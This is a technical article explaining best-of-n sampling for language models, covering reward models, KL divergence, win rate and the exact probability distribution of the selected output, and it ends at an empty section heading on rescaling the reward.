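# Best-of-n sampling as a policy

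## Reference models, reward models and the origin of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. A program draws n independent responses to the same prompt, scores each one with a reward function, and returns the response with the highest score. With n = 1, the program returns the model's only response. Early experiments used values of n from 4 to about two thousand.

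The response that best-of-n sampling returns is still random, because the n candidates are random. Best-of-n sampling therefore has its own probability distribution over responses, and one can work out exactly how it differs from the model's. Working this out requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward.

### A language model as a policy

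A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sampling software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until a stop token comes up. The whole response y to a prompt x is a *completion*, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

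π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A model's next-token probabilities determine the probability of every completion it could write. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and then gives the stop token a probability of 0.5. The one-word completion "Yes" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over longer completions that begin with "Yes".

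In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation. A language model is a policy once we choose what counts as an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual choice, in which the prompt is the situation and the entire completion is a single action. The episode ends after that action, since the completion does not determine the next prompt. Individual tokens can then be ignored, because only the probability and score of the whole completion matter.

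The model that supplies the n candidates is the *reference model*, written π_ref. It includes the decoding settings, most importantly the temperature, so changing the temperature changes π_ref even when the network's weights stay the same. A temperature below 1 sharpens the next-token probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so n draws would give n copies of the same text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used temperature 0 for its final human evaluations but went up to 0.7 to generate candidates for best-of-n.

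### Scores learned from comparisons

A reward function r(x, y) gives each completion a number. Sometimes an ordinary program can compute it, such as by checking the final answer to a maths problem. Nobody can write such a program to judge whether a summary is good, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a completion and outputs one number. The training data are usually pairs of completions for the same prompt, with a person's verdict on which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that this format is used because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

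To turn verdicts into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two completions have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. The higher-scoring completion is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained to write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the weights to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the summary the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. This is logistic regression on score differences. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

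That loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every completion for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0.

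The size of a gap also depends on assumptions about noise in the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which scores carry random noise, and the derivation assumes that the scale of that noise is 1. Setting the scale to 2 and doubling every score would give identical predictions. The shape of the noise matters too. Under the logistic curve above, the gap for a 99% preference is 4.6 times as wide as the gap for a 73% preference, while under a normal curve it is about 3.8 times as wide. None of these choices affects which of two completions scores higher, at least where people's preferences fit a single ordering, so comparisons determine the order of completions more firmly than the distances between them.

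*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the general point that, for picking outputs, it is enough to learn the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling, however uneven, that keeps the order. Best-of-n sampling picks only the highest-scoring output, so it gives the same result whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 1000.

The learned order can still be wrong. In the summarisation project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A network trained on a limited number of such judgements will also have errors of its own. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models favoured longer summaries. It is therefore useful to distinguish the *proxy reward*, which is the score used to select a completion, from the *true reward*, which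 is the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

### KL divergence and win rate

Any procedure that favours high-scoring completions yields a policy π that differs from π_ref. The usual measure of how much it differs is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler):

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), over completions y drawn from π

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this definition with the natural logarithm, which makes the unit a nat. They also use a toy reference model that is convenient here. It has two possible completions, one good (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), each with probability 1/2. Take a policy that gives the good completion with probability 3/4. The good completion has become 1.5 times as probable and the bad one half as probable, so

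D_KL = 0.75 · log 1.5 + 0.25 · log 0.5 ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

A policy that always gives the good completion has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats from the reference model, the maximum for any policy that favours the good completion. This maximum is higher when the reference model gives the good completion less often. If the reference model gave it once in a hundred draws, a policy that always gave it would have a divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. KL divergence is averaged over the new policy's outputs, so swapping the two distributions can change the result. In the first example, swapping them gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, though people often call it one.

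*Win rate* measures how much the policy improves on the reference model. It is the probability that a draw from the policy scores higher than a draw from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. In the toy example, the policy wins outright when it gives the good completion and the reference model gives the bad one, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two tie with probability 0.5, so the win rate is 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, or 62.5%. A policy identical to the reference model has a win rate of 50%. A policy that always gives the good completion reaches only 75%, because the reference model also gives it half the time. In the example where the good completion turns up once in a hundred draws from the reference model, a policy that always gives it would reach 99.5%.

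Like best-of-n itself, this number depends only on the order of the scores. Errors in the scores also affect it, so a response that wins on the proxy reward may not be the one a reader prefers. Papers often use the same or a similar name for a different figure, the share of comparisons in which human judges prefer a system's output to an alternative. The alternative may come from a person or another model, so percentages from different papers are rarely comparable.

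### The price of moving away

The main alternative to best-of-n sampling is to change the model's weights so that it produces high-scoring completions on the first try. Most methods for doing so start from one objective. For each prompt x, find the policy π that maximises

E_y∼π r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average reward of the policy's completions. The second is a penalty of β per nat for moving away from the reference model. In the toy example with β = 0.5, the policy that gives the good completion three times out of four has an average reward of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.065, for a net 0.685. The policy that always gives it has an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.347, for a net 0.653, so the policy closer to the reference model scores higher. At β = 0.1, the net values are 0.737 and 0.931, and the ranking reverses.

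Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising the policy as it moves away from the starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps completions similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy. They optimised one summarisation model several times against the same reward model, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and found that the penalty coefficient β strongly affected how far the policy moved. With β at 0.10, the trained policy was 3.8 nats from the starting model; at 0.07 it was 9.4 nats away, and at 0.05 it was 19.0. At 19 nats, a typical summary from the trained policy is over a hundred million times as probable under that policy as under the original model.

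The scale of the reward matters here, unlike in best-of-n sampling. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Training with this objective relies on the distances between scores, which the comparisons determine less firmly, and requires tuning β to suit them.

### Where best-of-n came from

The selection step in best-of-n sampling is a form of reranking, in which one system proposes candidates and a second ranks them. Liu and colleagues describe the reward model's role as reranking. Reward modelling has related roots. Stiennon and colleagues traced their approach to *learning to rank*, a body of work on ordering search results using explicit relevance ratings or records of what users clicked.

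Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked on summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their main method was PPO, and best-of-n appears largely in the appendices, as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They drew N summaries from a model that had learned to imitate human-written ones, scored them, and kept the best. Labelers compared some of the selected summaries, with N between 8 and 512, and their judgments were added to the training data for later reward models. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to evaluate metrics, by selecting the summaries a metric scored highest and asking people whether the results had improved. They did this with up to 2,048 candidates, for three reward models and for ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Selection on ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference,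 than selection on the reward models. Although they called best-of-n inefficient, they chose it for this test because it is simple and is unaffected by monotonic transformations of the score, which makes metrics with quite different scales comparable.

A year later, best-of-n sampling was central to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), also from OpenAI, which trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what they found. The system drew 4, 16 or 64 completions, each made up of a whole browsing session and a final answer, and returned the answer that the reward model ranked highest. All three models put forward for evaluation worked this way, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, drew 64 answers per question. Human judges preferred its selected answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, which is close to a win rate in the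 sense above, with people in place of the reward model. The judges preferred its selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Both papers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", which has caused confusion ever since. In statistics, the name refers to a procedure that John von Neumann described in 1951. To sample from a target distribution q using draws from another distribution p, one finds a constant M that the ratio q/p never exceeds, then accepts each draw with probability q/(Mp) and otherwise discards it and draws again. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes this procedure from best-of-n, while noting that many papers call best-of-n rejection sampling. In the toy example, suppose we want to turn the fifty-fifty model into one that gives the good completion three times out of four. Von Neumann's procedure accepts every good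 draw and one bad draw in three, and needs 1.5 draws on average. Best-of-2 always takes two draws and fails only if both are bad, so it also gives the good completion three times out of four. The resulting policy is the same, but von Neumann's procedure requires the target probabilities in advance, while best-of-2 requires only a way to tell which of two completions is better.

People who train language models have since given "rejection sampling" another meaning. Lambert uses the term for a training method that generates several completions per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tunes the model on them. In his usage, best-of-n sampling also generates and scores completions but does not change the model. He adds that related techniques are now common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

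## The sampling procedure and the policy it defines

For a given prompt x, best-of-n sampling takes three steps, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write as a three-line algorithm:

1. Draw n completions y₁, …, y_n independently from π_ref(·|x).
2. Compute the scores r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_n).
3. Return y_k, where k = argmax r(x, y_i), the position of the highest score.

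The best-of-n policy π^(n) is the probability distribution of what this procedure returns, so π^(n)(y|x) is the probability that it returns y for prompt x. With n = 1, the procedure returns its only draw, so π^(1) = π_ref. In the toy model with one good and one bad completion, each with probability 1/2, the procedure returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad. The good completion therefore has probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 75% for n = 2, 87.5% for n = 3 and 99.9% for n = 10.

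Since π^(n) is a policy, it can serve as the reference model for another round of selection. If each of three candidates is already the best of four samples, the winner is the best of twelve. Applying best-of-n twice therefore gives best-of-n², and *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train a model in stages.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return outputs that the reference model produced, and that the chance of finding a rare output depends on its probability and the number of draws. A completion that the model writes once in a thousand attempts has about a 6% chance of appearing among 64 draws.

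### Independent draws from one model

Step 1 requires the draws to be independent and to come from the same distribution. Suppose that in the toy model the second draw is a copy of the first half of the time and a fresh draw otherwise. Both draws are then bad with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so best-of-2 returns the good completion 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. Dependence can also help. If the program forced the second draw to differ from the first, one of the two would always be good. In both cases the output doesn't follow π^(2), so results about π^(2) don't apply.

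Researchers often generate a large pool of completions once and reuse it to study many values of n. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) draws N of M stored responses without replacement to compute its best-of-N results. If the M responses are independent, any N of them picked without looking at them are also independent draws. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, rely on the same fact when they average over all subsets of a pool. Drawing with replacement would be a mistake because the same stored response could be picked more than once. Half the time, the second pick from a pool of two would be the same text as the first, as in the copying example above.

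Candidates can also come from different models. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested selection among four responses per prompt: two from the same Llama 70B setup, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. Picking the highest-scoring response still works as a procedure, but there is no single reference model to compare the result with, and "n = 1" could mean any of three policies.

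### Scores that vary between runs

The definition treats r(x, y) as a function, so scoring the same completion twice must give the same number. A reward model with a single numerical output normally meets this condition. A language model judge that writes out its score may not, because its output can be random.

Suppose the scorer in the toy model makes random errors, rating a good candidate as bad or a bad one as good 10% of the time, independently for each candidate, and the program breaks ties at random. When one candidate is good and the other bad, best-of-2 now picks the good one 90% of the time, so its success rate falls from 75% to 70%. As n grows, the success rate approaches 90% instead of 100%, because many candidates get the top score and 10% of those are bad.

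When the scorer is random, we can still describe the policy exactly by treating the scorer's randomness as part of the draw. Each candidate is then a text paired with a random score, and best-of-n picks the pair with the highest score. A text's probability under the policy is the sum of the probabilities of picking it with each score it might have received.

Averaging several scorings reduces the noise. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents working in a command-line terminal. With one scoring, the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task 74.7% of the time. Averaging sixteen scorings raised this to 77.4%. The modest gain suggests that most of the judge's errors were consistent, which averaging cannot fix.

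The procedure uses only the proxy reward, so a reward model that is always wrong in the same way still defines a precise policy π^(n), though perhaps a bad one.

### Ties

If several candidates share the highest score, step 3 needs a rule for choosing among them. Beirami and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that every completion has a different reward. In practice, ties can be common. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Kwok and colleagues report a tie rate of 27% on Terminal-Bench for a judge that gives whole-number scores.

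Fortunately, every tie-break that ignores the text defines the same policy. Such a rule might take the first tied candidate, the last one, or one at random. To see why the choice makes no difference, fix the n scores and leave the texts unknown. The candidates are still independent of one another, and each one follows the reference model's distribution restricted to completions with that candidate's score. If the top score is s, the rule can pick any of the tied positions, and the text it finds there has the same distribution:

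P(return y | top score is s) = π_ref(y|x) / P(a reference draw scores s), for every y with r(x, y) = s

The tie-break does not appear on the right-hand side. Best-of-n therefore returns tied completions in proportion to their reference probabilities.

For example, suppose completions A and B have the same score, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and C has a lower score, with probability 0.6. Best-of-2 returns C only if both draws are C, which happens 36% of the time. The remaining 64% splits three to one between A and B, giving 48% for A and 16% for B. For instance, if the rule takes the first tied candidate, the ordered draws that return A are AA, AB, AC and CA, with probabilities 0.09, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.48.

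A tie-breaking rule that depends on the text can change the result. If the program always prefers B to A in a tie, perhaps because B is shorter, it returns B whenever B appears, which is 19% of the time, and A's probability falls to 45%. Sessa and colleagues break ties with an arbitrary fixed ordering of texts, which has this kind of effect. Removing duplicates before choosing at random also makes the choice depend on the text. If the draws are A, A and B, removing the duplicate lowers A's chance of being chosen from two thirds to one half.

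The number of ties matters much more than the rule for breaking them. If every completion gets the same score, π^(n) equals π_ref for every n. Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 to compare two responses, instead of scoring each separately, cut the tie rate on 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9%. With direct comparison, GPT-5 captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21.1%.

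### A policy without a probability table

Anyone who can sample from the reference model and score completions can sample from π^(n). Finding the probability of a particular text under π^(n) is harder. Running the procedure repeatedly and counting how often the text appears doesn't work for long texts, because almost none of them appears twice.

A text's probability under π^(n) is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a weight that depends on its reward rank. Computing the rank exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible texts with a lower reward, so *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by drawing fresh samples and counting how many score lower. Schweisthal and colleagues consider models whose interface returns text without probabilities. Even a text's reference probability can't be computed in that case, but one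 can still estimate how much more or less likely best-of-n makes the text, since this requires only comparing scores.

The policy also has no simple relationship with the reference model's next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a model writes two tokens, each independently good or bad with probability 1/2, and the reward is the number of good tokens. The last column of this table is for a variant, discussed below, that applies best-of-2 to each token separately.

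| Completion | Reference model | Best-of-2 | Best-of-2 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 4/16 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| good, bad | 4/16 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| bad, good | 4/16 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| bad, bad | 4/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

In the reference model, the second token is good half the time, regardless of the first. Under best-of-2, it is good 64% of the time after a good first token and 80% of the time after a bad one, because a completion that starts badly usually needs a good ending to be selected. Like any distribution over texts, π^(2) has next-token probabilities, but computing them requires knowing how all the possible continuations would score, which one pass through the reference model does not provide.

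### Selecting blocks instead of whole completions

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a blockwise version of best-of-n, which selects while the text is still unfinished. The program draws K continuations of, say, 16 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until it keeps a block that ends the text. If a block is as long as the whole completion, this is ordinary best-of-n.

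Selecting over shorter blocks gives a different policy. In the table, choosing the better of two candidates for each token produces two good tokens 9/16 of the time, compared with 7/16 for best-of-2 on whole completions. Both methods generate four tokens, but ordinary best-of-n cannot combine the good beginning of one candidate with the good ending of another.

Blockwise selection needs a scorer for unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues trained one to predict the average final reward if the reference model continued from that point. With this scorer, they reached the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. The user also waits for only one block before text appears, while ordinary best-of-n must finish all the candidates first. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared blockwise selection with best-of-n on 1,024 dialogue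 prompts, using the lowest of several rewards as its measure. Blockwise selection with four candidates per 16-token block did better than best-of-n with 16 candidates of 256 tokens each.

Selecting openings by the scorer's predictions can also rule out the best completions. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 1 in 40% of continuations and 0 in the rest. The scorer gives them 0.5 and 0.4, so the program discards the second opening whenever the first is available. Ordinary best-of-n with enough draws would almost certainly find a completion with reward 1.

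### Other ways to use several candidates

People sometimes confuse best-of-n with several other methods that generate or consider multiple answers. Suppose a model can give five completions when asked for 12 × 15, which is 180, and an imperfect reward model gives its highest score to a friendly wrong answer.

| Completion | Reference probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 170." | 0.35 | 0.2 |
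| "The answer is 190." | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| "12 × 15 = 190." | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| "120 + 60 = 180." | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| "Great question! It's 200." | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Suppose five draws happen to produce each completion once, in the order of the table. Best-of-5 returns 200.

*Majority voting* groups the completions by their final answer and returns the most common answer, which is 190. It doesn't need a reward model, but a program must be able to check whether two answers match, so it works for arithmetic but not for essays.

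*Beam search* builds a text token by token, without using the five draws. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts. If it keeps enough of them, it returns the most probable completion, "It's 170." Beirami and colleagues describe blockwise best-of-n as a simple form of beam search, since both discard partial texts along the way. But standard beam search ranks partial texts by the model's probabilities, while blockwise best-of-n ranks random samples by reward.

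For *classical rejection sampling*, suppose the target distribution gives each of the five completions a probability of 20%. The acceptance probabilities are then 1/7, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1, going down the table. Because acceptance is random, the procedure returns 180 about 17% of the time and 200 about 34% of the time for these five draws. The order of the draws also matters, while best-of-5 gives the same result in any order. Beirami and colleagues also use "rejection sampling" for a rule that keeps drawing until a score reaches a threshold.

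*Pass@n* is the probability that at least one of n draws is correct, and it does not return a completion. These five draws count as a success because 180 is among them. Over many sets of five draws, pass@5 is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Best-of-5 returns the correct answer only 45% of the time, because it picks 200 whenever that appears. Pass@100 is above 99.9%, but best-of-100 returns 180 in only 0.6% of runs.

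Pass@n is the accuracy that best-of-n would have with a perfect scorer, which gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Kwok and colleagues report that selecting with a perfect scorer would solve 98.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, but they pooled attempts from every system on the benchmark's leaderboard, so this figure is not the pass@n of any single reference model.

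## The policy's density: reweighting completions by reward rank

Best-of-n sampling only compares candidates with one another, so a completion's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the reference model's other outputs. The *reward rank* F(y) is the probability that a fresh draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability that the draw has the same score as y. If no other completion has that score, a tie can only come from drawing y again, so F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y|x).

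Beirami and colleagues give an example with three completions, which we call poor, fair and excellent. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A fresh draw scores no higher than the fair completion 90% of the time and lower 30% of the time, so the fair completion has F = 0.9 and F⁻ = 0.3. The poor completion has F = 0.3 and F⁻ = 0, and the excellent one has F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.9.

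### Deriving the density

Beirami and colleagues derive the policy's density by replacing each draw with a random number between 0 and 1. The completions are laid end to end along a line of length 1, from the lowest reward to the highest, and each covers a stretch as long as its probability. The poor completion covers 0 to 0.3, the fair one 0.3 to 0.9, and the excellent one 0.9 to 1. In general, y covers the stretch from F⁻(y) to F(y). Picking a point uniformly at random and returning the completion whose stretch contains it is equivalent to sampling from the reference model.

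Since the line runs from worst to best, the best of n draws is the completion under the rightmost of n random points. The rightmost point lies to the left of t only if all n points do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The probability that it lands on y's stretch is therefore

π^(n)(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

With n = 2, the excellent completion has probability 1² − 0.9² = 0.19, almost double its original 0.1.

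This proof assumes that all rewards are different and that the number of possible completions is finite. Amini and colleagues give a shorter proof that needs only the first assumption. F(y)ⁿ is the probability that all n draws score at most r(x, y), and F⁻(y)ⁿ is the probability that they all score less. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that the highest score is exactly r(x, y), which means that y is selected. They also write the result as a sum over the number of times y appears. For the excellent completion with n = 2, one appearance contributes 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and two appearances contribute 0.01, for the same total of 0.19.

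The formula gives these probabilities for the three completions:

| n | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.648 | 0.3439 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.4304 | 0.5695 |
| 16 | less than 0.0001 | 0.1853 | 0.8147 |

As the number of draws grows, the fair completion first gains probability and then loses it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that a new sample changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The winner moves from the left of a point t to its right if all n earlier points were to the left of t and the new one is to the right, which has probability tⁿ(1 − t). With a second draw, the winner crosses the border between poor and fair, at 0.3, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the border between fair and excellent, at 0.9, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The fair completion's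 probability therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.72. With a third draw, it gains 0.063 and loses 0.081. The gain is small because the poor completion rarely wins after two draws, so little of its probability is left to move to the fair one.

As n grows, the probability of every completion below the top eventually falls, because the completion's F is less than 1 and Fⁿ shrinks towards zero. By n = 5, the fair completion is already less probable than in the reference model.

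### The rank weight

The *rank weight* is the factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies a completion's probability. When all scores are different, we can find it by dividing the density by π_ref(y|x) = F − F⁻. Using the identity aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹), we get

π^(n)(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻) = Σ F^(n−1−l) · (F⁻)^l, summed over l = 0, 1, …, n − 1

For n = 2 the weight is F + F⁻, and for n = 3 it is F² + F·F⁻ + (F⁻)². In the example, best-of-2 multiplies the probabilities of the poor, fair and excellent completions by 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9. For best-of-4, the weights are 0.027, 1.08 and 3.439.

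Sessa and colleagues prove this by splitting the cases in which y wins according to where y first appears among the n draws, so each term in the sum corresponds to one position. If l draws come before y's first appearance, all of them must score strictly lower than y, which has probability (F⁻)^l. The n − 1 − l draws after it may score lower or be further copies of y, which has probability F^(n−1−l). Multiplying these two probabilities by π_ref(y|x), the probability of drawing y at that position, and summing over all n positions gives the density.

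Sessa and colleagues then rewrite the weight as a product:

F^(n−1) × [1 + F⁻/F + (F⁻/F)² + … + (F⁻/F)^(n−1)]

The bracket lies between 1 and n, while for any completion ranked below the top, F^(n−1) shrinks exponentially as n grows. Best-of-n can therefore lower a completion's probability by a much larger factor than it can raise it. With n = 64, no completion becomes more than 64 times as probable, but one with a reward rank of 0.5, in the middle of the reference model's outputs, becomes less probable by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

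Best-of-n never gives zero weight to a completion that the reference model can produce. It selects the worst completion only if all n draws are copies of it, so that completion's new probability is π_ref(y|x)ⁿ.

### Ties and pass-or-fail rewards

If several completions have the same score, F − F⁻ is the total probability of the whole tied group, and Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is the probability that the winner belongs to that group. Since a tie-break that ignores the text splits this in proportion to the members' reference probabilities, the probability of one member is

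π^(n)(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻)

The rank weight is the same as before, but the shorter formula Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ no longer gives the probability of a single completion. Schweisthal and colleagues prove the tied case directly for random tie-breaking. They suppose one of the n candidates is y. If t of the others tie with it and the rest score lower, y wins with probability 1/(t + 1). Averaging over t gives the same weight.

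In the earlier example of a tie, A and B shared the top score and had probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Both have F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.6, so their weight under best-of-2 is (1 − 0.36)/0.4 = 1.6, which again gives probabilities of 48% and 16%. The shorter formula would give 64%, the probability that either of them wins.

Many tasks have a reward that is either 1 or 0, such as a check on whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Let p be the probability that the reference model succeeds. The correct completions form one tied group with F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, and the incorrect ones form another with F = 1 − p and F⁻ = 0. The weights are

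- (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p for every correct completion
- (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ for every incorrect completion

If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, best-of-64 makes every correct completion about 47 times as probable and every incorrect one about half as probable. The total probability of success rises from 1% to 47%. As n grows, the weight of a correct completion approaches 1/p, which is 100 here. A higher weight would give the correct completions a total probability above 1.

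All correct completions have the same weight, so if the reference model writes a clumsy correct solution ten times as often as an elegant one, the best-of-n policy does too. Among these completions, the policy also preserves the proportion with errors that the reward doesn't detect, such as faulty reasoning that leads to a correct final answer.

### When every completion is rare

A long text usually has a tiny probability under the reference model. If it also has a score that few other texts share, F⁻ is almost equal to F, and all n terms in the rank weight are close to F^(n−1). The weight is then approximately n·F^(n−1), and the density becomes

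π^(n)(y|x) ≈ n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y|x)

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use this version in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They assume that no two completions have the same reward and that the reference distribution is continuous. The continuity assumption can't be true of text, since a model can only write countably many different responses, but they consider it mild because the number of possible responses is vast and each has a low probability.

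The same formula follows from the random points on the line. The rightmost of n points is left of u with probability uⁿ, and differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives it this way and notes that it is the Beta(n, 1) distribution. In the continuous limit, the winner's reward rank follows this distribution for every prompt, reference model and reward function. For example, the winner of 16 draws is in the reference model's top 10% with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

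A completion gains probability when its weight n·F^(n−1) is greater than 1, which happens when F is greater than n^(−1/(n−1)). With n = 2, the top half of the reference model's outputs gains probability. With n = 4 it is the top 37%, with n = 16 the top 17%, and with n = 64 the top 6%. A completion at rank 0.9 gains the most at n = 9 or 10, when it becomes 3.9 times as probable as under the reference model.

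Rank depends on the reference model, so best-of-n can make the same text more probable under one model and less probable under another. A mediocre answer might have rank 0.95 under a weak model and 0.4 under a strong one. Best-of-4 would make it about 3.4 times as probable for the weak model and about a quarter as probable for the strong one.

Each of the n terms in the exact weight lies between (F⁻)^(n−1) and F^(n−1), so the exact weight lies between n(F⁻)^(n−1) and the approximation, n·F^(n−1). For a completion near the top with a probability of one in a million and no ties, these limits differ by less than 0.01% when n = 64. The approximation fails badly in the three-completion example. With n = 4, it gives the fair completion a weight of 4 × 0.9³ = 2.916, and multiplying by 0.6 gives an impossible probability of 1.75.

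The continuous formula can be inaccurate even for long texts, because many of them can have the same reward. Suppose a language model judge gives its top score to 10% of a model's outputs. Then F − F⁻ is 0.1 for each of those outputs, however rare it is individually. With n = 64, their exact weight is just under 10, while the continuous formula gives 64.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gave an early version of the density. Lower scores were better there, so it used (1 − F)^(K−1) in place of F^(n−1), where K is the number of candidates. It divided the result by a normalising constant Z, the average of (1 − F)^(K−1) over the reference model's outputs. Since Z is at most 1, leaving it out gives an easily computed lower bound on the probability. In the continuous limit Z is exactly 1/K, so the bound is too low by a factor of K and, with 16 candidates, understates each text's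 log-probability by log 16 ≈ 2.8 nats.

### The cap on how much a completion can gain

The rank weight is a sum of n terms, none greater than 1, so it can't exceed n. A completion's weight comes close to n if the completion scores higher than nearly everything else the reference model writes and is so rare that it almost never appears twice among the n draws. In the example, the excellent completion's weight is only 3.439 with n = 4 because the completion appears more than once in about 5% of sets of four draws, and the extra copies don't make it more likely to be selected.

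*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) observes that any rule for selecting one of n independent draws, not just best-of-n, produces a distribution whose density ratio to the original is bounded. n is always a valid bound because a rule can only return y if y is among the draws. Each draw is y with probability π_ref(y|x), so the probability that y appears at all is at most n·π_ref(y|x). Even a rule that returns y whenever it appears therefore can't make y more than n times as probable.

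This limits how closely selection can imitate other policies. If a policy makes some completion a thousand times as probable as the reference model does, no way of choosing among fewer than a thousand draws from the reference model can reproduce that policy exactly. Best-of-n would need more than a hundred million draws per prompt to give typical summaries from OpenAI's 19-nat summarisation policy the probability they have under that policy.

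A completion that the reference model can't produce has probability zero under best-of-n for every n. For example, some sampling software keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and discards the rest. Best-of-n can then never return a text containing a discarded token, however highly the reward function would have scored it.

### Rescaling the reward

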